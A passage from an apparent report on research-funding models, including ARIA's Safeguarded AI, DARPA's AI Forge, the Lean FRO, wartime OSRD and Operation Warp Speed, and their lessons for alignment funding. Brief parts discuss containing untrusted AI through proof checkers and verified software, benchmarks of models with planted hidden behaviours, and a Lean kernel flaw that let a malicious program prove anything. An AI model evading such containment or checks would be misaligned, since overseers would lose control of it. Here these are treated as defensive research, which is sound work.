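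An agency that worked exactly as its founders hoped would still have a two-in-three chance of no such success. If it had none, reviewers could not tell it apart from an agency that would never have one. Some shorter-term comparisons are encouraging. ARPA-E's awards lead to patents more often than similar awards from the rest of the Energy Department, and to papers at least as often, but the offices fund different kinds of work.

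DARPA has had longer to succeed, and its admirers point to the internet and GPS. They chose those examples because they worked, and there is no list of failures to compare them with. As of 2018, only two academic researchers had gained access to the agency's internal archives. DARPA has also changed its methods several times. In the 1960s, when it paid for the research behind the internet, it mostly funded good people and managed them loosely. Two later directors, in 1975–77 and 2001–08, put more weight on milestones that projects had to meet to avoid being canceled. The internet is therefore poor evidence for strict milestones.

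Congress told ARPA-E to start projects quickly and "just as quickly terminate or restructure" those that missed their milestones. In practice, the agency extended projects more often than it cut them. In Goldstein and Kearney's sample, the average project ran for 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2, and the average award grew from $2.1 million to $2.4 million. ARPA-E was, however, far more likely to end projects that missed major milestones. Azoulay and colleagues think ending such projects limits the cost of funding controversial ideas, but there is no evidence on whether the agency stopped the right ones, because no one can observe what a canceled project would have achieved.

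The value of being able to stop depends on how much the milestones reveal. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing something worth $20 million. Reaching the first milestone costs $1 million, and finishing costs $2 million more. The average result per project is then:

| Policy | Calculation | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Finish every project | 0.10 × 20 − 3 | loss of $1.0M |
| Stop at the milestone, which identifies every future success | 0.10 × (20 − 2) − 1 | gain of $0.8M |
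| Stop at the milestone, which wrongly ends half the future successes | 0.05 × (20 − 2) − 1 | loss of $0.1M |

An agency with good milestones can fund long shots that would otherwise lose money, but most of that benefit disappears if the milestones are poor. Capecchi's gene-targeting work, for example, might well have missed an early milestone.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the closest thing alignment research has to an ARPA program. ARIA also gives program directors wide powers, and its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, used to run a DARPA program on software security. The program's budget is somewhat more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give in 2026, but ARIA is spreading it over about three and a half years, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027.

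The first program director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. They would write a mathematical model of something like a power grid and a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI, kept in a secure facility, would design a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller met the specification. A small, simple program that people trusted would check the proof. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper, and hoped that working examples would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only in this way. A correct proof would protect people only as far as the model and the specification matched the real world.

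The program had three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding:** the mathematical languages and software for writing models, specifications and proofs.
- **Machine learning:** training AI systems to use those tools.
- **Applications:** trying the method in areas such as energy networks, supply chains and clinical trials.

ARIA funded many teams to work on the theory behind the scaffolding. Its *Funded projects* lists at least 18, with expertise in fields such as probability, logic and category theory, including teams from Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn. Their work was meant to contribute to a single document defining the new languages.

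ARIA's call for machine learning proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a single UK nonprofit. ARIA did not expect companies and universities to meet its standards for governance and security, so they had to set up a separate nonprofit to receive the money. Applicants had to find at least £3.6 million elsewhere. They could write up to 10 pages about their research and 40 about how they would run the organization. ARIA had already paid up to five teams to work on proposals for three and a half months.

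ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from late November, Dalrymple explained that each new leading AI model over the previous year had been better than expected. Dalrymple had come to think that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the skills the new nonprofit was supposed to develop, and that ARIA would most likely reject every applicant. When Dalrymple mentioned this to colleagues close to the application deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" On a call soon afterward, the chief executive at the time agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

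ARIA changed the program again in 2026. According to the program's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. It explained that fast progress had disproved the idea that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

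*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the program's revised plan, drops the original goal of building agreement around gatekeepers because timely international consensus had become less likely. The program now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write software and control systems with proofs that they are correct, mainly to make society more resilient. It has two technical areas, tooling and applications. The stated advantage of using proofs is that a simple checker can verify them no matter how an AI found them.

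Proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of labor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, notes that verifying one small operating system core of 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA is betting that AI will greatly reduce this labor. The call offered £20 million to fund three to six teams building verified security software, at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent team to attack it. The projects work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build, one for the attackers to try to break the result, and one to review the results and choose the next target.

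In September ARIA made the call rolling, with quarterly reviews. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 30 November as the date applicants in the current cycle would hear back. In early December the program's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, still listed the first cybersecurity winners as unannounced.

The canceled award shows how quickly a mission agency can change course. A few people dropped nearly a third of the program's plan after a couple of conversations. The award was also easy to cancel because ARIA had not signed a contract. Stopping a year later would have meant closing a new organization with staff and a secure site. But ARIA's stated reason covers only part of the award's purpose. Better commercial models may replace the nonprofit's technical work, but they do not provide an independent organization with a public-interest board, which was the subject of most of the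 application. The nonprofit was also supposed to take over maintaining the tools in 2027, and Ammann lists who will now do that as an open question.

Safeguarded AI is also less of an alignment program than it was. Verified software can help contain an untrusted AI system, which is useful for AI control. But Ammann acknowledges that the program's gains from AI still depend on how aligned and reliable the models are, and asks whether it is safe to assume that they will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The program now relies on that assumption more than it tests it. This is a risk of directing research by a single plan. When the plan changed, the funding for the original goal moved too, and no other program director at ARIA was pursuing that goal by another route.

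### AI Forge

AI Forge, a newer US program, is closer to alignment in its subject matter. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it jointly, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as the program's three areas. It argues that companies neglect many of the AI problems that matter most for national security because solving them would not make money soon, an argument close to the friction condition.

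AI Forge starts from a shared list of research challenges rather than one program director's idea. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies agreed on the list at a workshop in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026). After the workshop, the agencies asked US universities what they could contribute, and they plan to update the list every six months. Govly, a site that lists government contracts, gives the expected funding as $750,000 to $3 million per project for up to a year, with the results shared under open-source licenses. NSF said in June that the forum would launch in the summer and that a nonprofit would run it.

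| | ARPA-E's battery program | Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity call | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | One program director | One program director | Companies and agencies, by consensus |
| Goal | Batteries at $250 per kilowatt-hour or less | Security software with proofs, which attackers then test | Progress on a list of research challenges |
| Who does the work | Ten teams from companies, universities and national laboratories | Three to six building teams and one attacking team | US universities |
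| Money per team | $3.5M on average | £2.5–3.5M | $0.75–3M |
| When the direction can change | Quarterly reviews of each project | Every eight weeks | Every six months |

Reviewing the challenges every six months should make AI Forge less likely to fall behind the technology, as Safeguarded AI's machine learning plan did. Involving the companies early may also make them more likely to use the results. But a list that eight companies and more than 15 agencies can agree on will probably leave out ideas that only one of them believes in, which ARPA-E's program directors deliberately funded. It may also leave out problems that the companies would rather outsiders didn't study.

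## Focused research organizations

ARPA-E's battery program paid ten teams to pursue one goal by different routes. A focused research organization (FRO) spends its whole budget on one full-time team, which builds a single tool, dataset or method, makes it available to other researchers, and then disbands or hands the work to a permanent organization. The funding is concentrated and the work is steered, but the team usually writes its own plan.

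### The gap between laboratories and companies

The cost of sequencing a million DNA bases has fallen from over $5,000 to less than a penny over the past two decades. Biologists now use sequencing for purposes its engineers never foresaw, such as identifying species from traces in air and water. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025), argue that many fields lack some smaller tool of this kind, and that no existing institution has a good reason to build it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, academic incentives discourage mid-sized, cross-disciplinary teams and projects that may never yield a paper. Companies have little reason to make something that everyone can use for free.

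Adam Marblestone had run into the problem at MIT, while trying to organize large brain-mapping projects. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up FROs and has launched almost a dozen. The next year they set out the model in *Nature* with four co-authors (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*). Convergent's practice has since moved away from that proposal in some respects:

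| | *Nature* proposal, 2022 | Convergent's account, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $20–100M | $20–50M |
| Length | About 5 years | 3–7 years |
| Staff | Full-time scientists, engineers and executives | 10–30 full-time employees |
| Milestones | Fixed in advance, such as a tenfold gain in a measurement's resolution | A fixed long-term aim, with nearer goals redrawn several times a year |

The most important change is in how Convergent sets milestones. It first copied DARPA's practice of writing specific numerical targets into contracts, but found that teams could not forecast the right targets years ahead. It now asks for a few go/no-go points, at which a team may have to abandon the project, and lets the team revise its goals in between. This is probably better management, but it makes an FRO harder to judge from outside, because a team can avoid missing its goals by revising them.

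FROs also have difficulty raising more money halfway through, so Convergent tries to secure as much of the budget as possible at the start. A mission agency can afford long shots because it can stop them early, and a funder that pays up front gives up some of that ability. Convergent is looking for ways to start projects with only enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical.

### The Lean FRO

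Lean is a proof assistant. Users write mathematical proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Leonardo de Moura began the project at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. Mathematicians adopted it and built Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics. For several years, de Moura and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, were the only people writing Lean itself. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), de Moura says of the FRO's funding, "Without this money, it would be impossible to run," because users had come to expect a finished product from what was still a research project.

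Convergent approached the pair in the fall of 2021, and the Lean FRO opened in July 2023 with a five-year mission. It hired eleven people in its first year, and slides by Breitner, one of its engineers, list about 20 people in 2025. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million in 2025, which the FRO and a separate Mathlib team split equally (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). Amazon made the largest donation in the FRO's history in July 2026. It was presumably more than $5 million, though Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* does not give the amount.

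According to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Gerko's half-share pays for five engineers over three years, or about $330,000 per person per year. At that rate, 20 people would cost $6.7 million a year and $33 million over five years. The actual total budget is probably somewhat lower, since the team started smaller, but it falls within Convergent's usual range.

The FRO publishes its plans, so its results can be set beside them. The table compares some of its goals for August 2024 to July 2025 with what followed:

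| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Grind, a tool that fills in routine steps of a proof | Released in August 2025, with over 2,800 uses in Mathlib by January 2026 |
| A new code generator, if time allowed | Released in August 2025 |
| Parallel processing and a module system, to handle larger projects | Both available by January 2026, when opening all of Mathlib took 3 GB of memory, down from 6 GB |
| A cloud cache, so that users can download prebuilt files | Partly built by January 2026, with its use for Mathlib still a goal for that year |
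| A standard library covering all basic data types | Unfinished: the plan that runs to February 2027 aims to bring the basic parts close to their final form |

The Lean FRO delivered most of what it promised, and the two largest items were only a month late, though this record comes from the FRO's own reports. Its first-year plan proposed tracking the "overhead factor", the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose. The factor was often above 20, and it reflects the effort of using Lean better than any count of users does, but the plan for September 2026 onward does not mention it.

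That plan also covers six months instead of a year, because the team thinks its field is changing too fast for annual plans. It excludes a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are already good at finding bugs.

### Lean and the proofs of 2026

The number of Lean users grew quickly. People installed its main editing software over 30,000 times in 2024 and roughly twice as often in 2025, bringing the total since the start of 2024 to over 90,000 by January 2026. AI companies then gave Lean a much larger role. If Lean's kernel accepts an AI's proof, mathematicians can know it is correct without following the argument.

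In September 2026 OpenAI wrote out its results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, entirely in Lean. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), a competing team held back one of its results because the Lean check had not finished. OpenAI later released the Lean version, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports, so anyone can run the check.

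Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, describes trying to check it. His own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. According to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page, one of the FRO's targets was to handle million-line proofs. Lean has exceeded that target, although few mathematicians own a machine that could compile this proof.

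Buzzard also notes that Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. For example, one natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. That is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

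The kernel can have faults too: in July 2026 a researcher found that a malicious program could make it accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. The FRO released a fix on 28 July, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). It now plans a command that lets any user recheck a proof with independently written kernels, and it runs a public registry of statements that Lean has verified. An academic laboratory would get little credit for such maintenance, which is a good argument for paying a team to do it.

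### How much of this the FRO caused

Lean was ten years old when the FRO opened. Volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean's current version that month, having done most of the work without the FRO. In 2021, a week before Convergent's first approach, the billionaire Charles Hoskinson had given Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a center devoted to Lean. In July 2024, a year after the FRO opened, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean and Mathlib to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Outsiders still write some of the best improvements to Lean. One 2025 release cut the computation needed to build Mathlib by 9.7%, and a single outside contributor was responsible for 8.1 of those 9.7 percentage points.

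The FRO therefore probably made Lean faster, easier to use and more dependable shortly before AI companies needed it, though some of those companies might have paid for the work themselves. Coq and Isabelle, two older proof assistants without an FRO, have not spread in the same way, but mathematicians had already begun to adopt Lean before 2023. Convergent deserves some credit for its timing. It picked Lean early, on a hunch that better tools for mathematics would help many other fields, and the FRO's first plan already described Lean as a good language for AI systems to write proofs in.

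Commercial demand has also tied the FRO's leaders to companies. De Moura works for Amazon as well as the FRO. Ullrich (2026) announced in October that he was joining &Truth, a start-up that works on proving software correct, while keeping his post at the FRO. De Moura told Computer Weekly that Lean needs an independent nonprofit to keep its community of contributors growing. These second jobs bring Lean closer to its users, but they could also give two companies influence over a public tool.

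### Biology, and the end of the term

The record in biology is thinner. E11 Bio, which launched in 2021 as one of the first FROs, is building an imaging system meant to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. The Parallel Squared Technology Institute works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and has described methods for analyzing nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel, an impressive gain by most standards. But Marblestone and Gamick don't report E11 Bio's progress toward its target or say what target Parallel Squared set, so a funder can't use their account to judge either FRO against its plan.

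Convergent asks each FRO to plan from the start to become a permanent foundation, a state-supported service or a company. In 2025 Marblestone and Gamick reported a first wave of these transitions but named no FRO that had completed one. The Lean FRO is meant to disband in 2028 and become a foundation like those that support the Linux operating system and the Rust programming language. A fixed lifespan suits an FRO that builds a dataset, because other people can keep using the data after the team has gone. Software like Lean needs staff for as long as anyone depends on it, as the kernel bug showed, so the Lean FRO will succeed only if someone agrees to fund its successor.

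### The state of the evidence

No one has compared FROs with another way of spending the same money. Convergent, the FROs and their donors supply nearly all the published results, and they naturally write about the projects that went well. The Institute for Progress' *Fund Organizations, Not Projects*, which favors experimenting with such organizations, says that many of the new research organizations outside universities are too new to have clear results. A study of whether FROs could strengthen British research is under way, but Convergent's UK arm is a partner in it (University of Glasgow, *Focused Research Organisations*, December 2025).

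Convergent has the applications it would need to compare the teams it chose with those it narrowly rejected, which would be more informative. When Convergent and ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, invited proposals, nearly 100 teams applied and five joined a six-month program to develop their ideas. Stafford and colleagues considered even ten awards far too few for a trial of lotteries, so a comparison based on five could show only an enormous effect. It would be easier for each FRO to publish, before it starts, its targets and its best guess at what other people will build in the meantime.

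Governments have started to adopt the model without waiting for evidence that it works. A British government program has given initial support to Bind Research, an FRO that studies proteins without a fixed shape, which are hard to target with drugs. The White House's AI Action Plan recommends long-term agreements with FROs. NSF has gone furthest in the United States. In late 2025 it announced "Tech Labs", which would pay full-time teams outside the usual university structure as they met milestones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* called it the first FRO-like scheme to rely mainly on federal money. NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. It opened the competition in May under the name X-Labs, with $1.5 billion and a first call for work on quantum technology and sensing, according to Quantum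 Computing Report's *NSF Launches $1.5 Billion Independent X-Labs Initiative Targeting Quantum and Sensing Technologies* (2026). NSF has since added a call on AI for physical systems.

X-Labs can fund larger projects than Convergent does. A team can receive up to $1.5 million to prepare and then up to $50 million a year, so it could spend as much in one year as a Convergent FRO does over its whole life. At the maximum rate, the $1.5 billion would support six teams for five years. NSF also wants platforms that private investors will take up, whereas Convergent looks for tools that investors have no reason to fund. Protection against misaligned AI is more like the tools Convergent looks for.

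### Alignment work with a definable product

To use an FRO well, a funder has to be able to describe the product before work starts and check it when work ends. Parts of alignment research meet that condition and others do not:

| Task | What a funder could specify | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software for studying a model's internal computations | That it runs on open models up to a stated size, at a stated cost | New model designs could break it |
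| A benchmark of models with planted flaws | The number of models, each with a documented hidden behavior | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Verified software for confining AI agents | A named program, and a proof that it enforces a written policy | The policy may overlook the route an agent takes |
| A set of expert judgments on research proposals | Thousands of confident comparisons, where *TASTE* had 92 | Experts may go on disagreeing |
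| Working out what it would mean for an AI's goals to be right | Nothing yet | The team could finish without anyone agreeing that it had succeeded |
| Showing that a training method will work on far more capable models | Nothing until such models exist | Success on today's models may not carry over |

Verified software has the clearest product, because anyone can tell whether the proof is finished. In April 2026 the messaging service Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO set out to prove in Lean that Signal's protocol and the code that runs it are correct (de Moura 2026, *Lean*). At the old rate of about 340 lines per person per year, twenty people would verify about 34,000 lines in five years. AI should raise that rate a great deal. Amazon reports that one scientist, using a language model and Lean, proved a critical part of its Aurora database correct in a fraction of the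 time manual work would have taken.

Faster AI progress can also make an FRO pointless. ARIA canceled its £18 million machine learning nonprofit, which would have resembled an FRO, largely for that reason. But better models made Lean more valuable, because Lean can check the proofs they write. A funder considering an alignment FRO should therefore ask whether more capable AI would use its product or replace it. Verified containment software and benchmarks of flawed models look fairly safe by that test. A specialized model for alignment research does not, since a general model might overtake it within months.

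Concrete proposals are still few. The UK call drew on ARIA's areas of interest, including mathematics for safe AI, and at least one of the five teams in the six-month program was developing hardware-enabled governance for AI. This usually means building ways to check or limit how people use AI chips into the chips themselves. Such work is closer to AI security than to alignment, but it could produce a defined device that others can test. Marblestone and Gamick expected the partnership to lead to at least one new FRO. They also listed the control of AI systems among the urgent problems for which Convergent was investigating possible FROs, but they didn't describe a particular project. The largest new alignment organization, Resolution, is open-ended, so it is not an FRO.

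An alignment FRO would have to hire from the same pool as the AI companies. Convergent has found it easier than expected to attract good scientists, but admits it struggles to match large technology companies for the best-paid positions. An alignment FRO would also need time to set up and produce results. The Lean FRO opened about 21 months after Convergent's first approach and released grind 25 months after that, even though it started with a working product and a large community of users. On the same schedule, an FRO that a funder first discussed in December 2026 would open around September 2028 and release its first major tool around October 2030. A team that already had a prototype could move faster, and ARIA's six-month program was partly meant to shorten the first stage.

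## Wartime and pandemic research programs

Research programs can start much faster than the Lean FRO did. In 1940, scientists at MIT began work on radar for the US government less than five months after President Roosevelt approved the committee that funded them, and months before anyone finalized a contract. Wars and pandemics are the closest precedents for the deadline facing alignment research, because a weapon or vaccine that arrives after the crisis has lost much of its value.

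### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

In June 1940, as France fell to Germany, a group of scientists led by Vannevar Bush, president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create a committee that would put civilian scientists to work on military problems. The committee had eight members and no other staff. A year later it became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine. OSRD spent $536 million in all (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) through over 2,500 contracts.

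*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) chose what to fund. Its director, Vannevar Bush, first required that a project help win the current war. He therefore put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he expected to matter only in later wars. Ideas for weapons research came from OSRD's own scientists, the military and Allied governments. OSRD's divisions turned ideas into plans with a cost and a likely contractor, a committee voted on the plans weekly, and Bush made the final decision. In medicine, laboratories sent in proposals, committees of leading researchers graded them, and OSRD usually followed the grades.

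OSRD steered what people worked on much more than how they did it. A contract stated the problem in general terms and left the method to the researchers. It typically ran for about six months, and both sides understood that OSRD would extend it if the work was going well. The agency could review a project within a week, and contractors almost always started under a letter of intent, weeks or months before they signed a contract. A series of short contracts is a poor way to encourage exploration in Manso's model, but OSRD mostly wanted scientists to apply what they already knew. James Conant, one of its leaders, wrote that "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account."

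The agency also concentrated its money. MIT and Caltech together received about 40% of it, and ten universities received 61.5%. OSRD preferred contractors who could start with the fewest new staff and the least new equipment. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that it relied on elite institutions its leaders already knew, which would limit the range of ideas and delay victory. He was probably right that it missed some ideas, but OSRD did spread the work more widely when a problem came apart into pieces:

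| Program | Who did the work | Rival approaches | Result during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | One MIT laboratory, which grew from about 20 people to nearly 4,000 | Few: one main technology, improved step by step | Over 100 radar systems |
| Atomic fission | Nearly 50 contractors, with the main teams at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago | Five ways of making bomb material | A working bomb, after the Army took over |
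| Penicillin | Drug companies, universities and a government laboratory | Growing it from mold, or synthesizing it | Mold-grown penicillin for Allied troops; synthesis failed |
| Malaria | Over 100 companies and institutions supplied information on compounds | Over 14,000 compounds tested in animals and 80 in people | An existing drug cut cases sharply; the best new one came too late |

When someone suggested dividing the MIT laboratory among several universities, OSRD's weapons committee refused because the parts of a radar set depended on each other. But it moved the work on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard. The two laboratories were close enough to test radar sets and jammers on each other from their rooftops.

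Bush and others first thought synthesis was the best way to make large quantities of penicillin, and OSRD pursued it while drug companies learned to grow more from mold. Growing it from mold proved the better method, and monthly output reached nearly 650 billion units in June 1945, enough for roughly 650,000 patients. But companies had reportedly been slow to build plants because a successful synthetic drug would have made them worthless. A funder that backs two competing methods can slow the better one unless it also takes on some of the risk of building production capacity.

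### Five routes to the bomb

OSRD's fission research, which the Army later absorbed into the Manhattan Project, is the best-known case of a funder backing rival methods against a deadline. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor (then called a "pile"). By May 1942 there were five candidate methods:

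| Method | How it works | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuge | Spins uranium gas so that the heavier atoms move outward | Abandoned by spring 1943 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Pushes the gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster | Full-size plant |
| Electromagnetic separation | Bends a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets, which turn lighter atoms more sharply | Full-size plant |
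| Graphite pile | Makes plutonium in a reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons | Full-size reactors |
| Heavy-water pile | Does the same with heavy water | Dropped soon after the centrifuge |

At first, OSRD's predecessor spent only a few hundred thousand dollars on the program, and its leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. They asked physicists who were not deeply involved in the research to review it. The reviewers recommended a much larger effort but thought useful results were years away. Bush took the question to Roosevelt in October 1941, and Roosevelt told him to proceed.

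In 1942 the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five methods of producing bomb material before they knew whether any would work at scale. They feared that Germany was also working on a bomb and that even a short delay could be catastrophic. In December the Chicago team produced the first controlled chain reaction, but its pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. By spring 1943 there was enough evidence to drop the centrifuge. OSRD handed its contracts to the Army on 1 May, and the first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945.

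OSRD's fission contracts, which covered research on all five methods, came to $19 million, or about 1% of the Manhattan Project's total cost of about $2 billion. Pursuing several methods became very expensive only once factory construction began. The Army still built plants for three methods, and it needed all of them. The test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium from graphite reactors, and uranium for the Hiroshima bomb passed through several separation plants in turn.

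One of those plants used a sixth method, thermal diffusion, which was not on OSRD's list. A physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory had developed it with Navy money. According to Gross and Sampat, the laboratory had regarded Bush's committee as a competitor. The Army built a plant for the method in 1944, when the other uranium plants were behind schedule. The method probably saved only a little time, but it was available because the Navy could fund it without OSRD's consent.

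### What the war effort left behind

*Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) summarizes the two economists' findings on OSRD's lasting effects. Regions that did a lot of wartime research, including those around Boston and in what became Silicon Valley, produced more inventions for decades afterward and gained more start-ups and jobs. This growth did not vary with how many government-funded patents a region produced after the war, so it seems to have sustained itself, though Gross and Sampat call that evidence preliminary. Medical research received less than 5% of OSRD's budget and preceded a surge in new drugs. OSRD chose places with strong laboratories, so some of these regions might have grown faster anyway.

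Pfizer was a chemical manufacturer whose skill in fermenting citric acid got it into the penicillin program. It averaged 3.4 patents a year between 1930 and 1945, and 42.8 a year in the 1950s, by which time it was a drug company. The MIT radar laboratory, known as the Rad Lab, trained many young physicists and engineers who later ran laboratories and universities.

These effects matter to a funder who is unsure when advanced AI will arrive. If it takes 25 years, a hurried program started now would still leave behind trained people, software and working groups. The war also pulled scientists away from other subjects, and nobody knows what they would otherwise have discovered.

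### Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020, three weeks after the first confirmed COVID-19 case in the United States, a White House adviser called for a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines. Operation Warp Speed followed in the spring, with the aim of delivering hundreds of millions of vaccine doses by the end of the year. The fastest development of any previous vaccine had taken four years. Gross and Sampat (2021) describe the program's methods in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, but caution that it was secretive and still running when they wrote.

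Most of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a small agency that could sign large contracts quickly. Its spending authority for 2014 to 2018 was less than $3 billion. By April 2021 its COVID-19 contracts totaled $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. The NIH, the usual funder of medical research, had awarded about $4 billion.

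Warp Speed chose vaccines that seemed likely to enter trials by the end of 2020 and that companies could manufacture quickly in bulk. It spread them over different technologies and ran them in parallel. It also paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and agreed in advance to buy the successful ones. Of the eight vaccines it supported, six were public knowledge by mid-2021:

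| Technology | Vaccine | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Pfizer/BioNTech | Emergency authorization in December 2020 |
| mRNA | Moderna | Emergency authorization in December 2020 |
| Viral vector | Johnson & Johnson | Emergency authorization in February 2021 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca | No authorization, though many other countries used it |
| Protein with a booster ingredient | Novavax | Emergency authorization in July 2022 |
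| Protein with a booster ingredient | Sanofi/GSK | No authorization |

The first and last vaccine authorizations came nineteen months apart, although every company was hurrying. A cautious funder choosing a single vaccine in early 2020 might well have picked Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's largest vaccine makers, over Moderna, which had never brought a product to market. Backing several technologies protected Warp Speed in case it misjudged which company was best.

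The six vaccines were only partly independent, however, because they all targeted the virus's spike protein. If that had been the wrong target, they would probably have failed together, just as ARPA-E's battery teams would have if their shared goal had been wrong. Scientists had good evidence for the target from earlier work on related coronaviruses.

Buying manufacturing capacity early makes sense when delay would cost far more than wasted factories. Gross and Sampat cite an estimate by the economists Cutler and Summers that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion through 2021. Spread evenly over 22 months, that is about $24 billion a day. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those losses would save $2.4 billion a day, so $20 billion in vaccine contracts would pay for themselves if they brought the vaccine forward a little over eight days.

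Warp Speed's own contribution is harder to isolate. Pfizer, which finished first, took an advance purchase agreement but no development money, though its partner BioNTech had German government support. A big guaranteed buyer might therefore have been enough for a company that could pay for its own trials. Moderna, a much smaller company, needed more help. The program missed its end-of-2020 dose target, and states struggled at first to distribute the doses they had.

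### RECOVERY and the trials that were too small

Coordination did more for drug treatment. In the spring of 2020, doctors had many existing drugs that might help COVID-19 patients and no evidence about which ones did. The British RECOVERY trial used one protocol in hospitals across the country. According to *COVID-19 clinical trials*, its designers wrote the protocol in two days and modeled it on large, simple heart attack trials from the 1980s. Almost any patient hospitalized with COVID-19 could join. A central system assigned treatments at random, staff collected no extra samples or data, and the main outcome was whether the patient died.

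RECOVERY enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and had more than 11,000 by mid-June. By then it had shown that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were prescribing, did not reduce deaths, and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced them by about a third among patients on ventilators and a fifth among others receiving oxygen.

Doctors learned very little from most other trials. *Trends in COVID-19 therapeutic clinical trials* (2021), by Bugin and Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration, found that only about 5% of the arms in treatment trials (groups of patients assigned to one treatment) were both randomized and large enough to give a useful answer.

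A short calculation shows why size mattered so much. Suppose 25% of patients die without a drug and 20% die with it. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,460 patients

A trial with 50 patients in each group would detect the effect only about 9% of the time. Thirty such trials would use 3,000 patients, about as many as a single trial with a 90% chance of detecting it. Researchers could combine the results of the thirty trials if all had used the same treatment and outcome, but when each hospital designs its own trial, the treatments or outcomes usually differ.

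The US coordinated clinical research better during World War II than during COVID-19. The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development bought most of the scarce early penicillin and gave it to hospitals in exchange for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. During COVID-19, according to Gross and Sampat, no comparable American body looked for gaps in research or prevented duplication, and many trials tested the same drug, hydroxychloroquine.

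Alignment researchers could have the same problem. If twenty teams test safeguards on different models, against different attacks, with different definitions of failure, a funder can't pool the results or tell which safeguard is best. A shared test would fix much of this. Researchers would measure results the same way but still choose their own methods, so a funder could combine the test with many small, independent grants. The test would do harm if everyone began designing safeguards just to pass it, a risk that doesn't arise when medical trials count deaths.

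### Fast Grants

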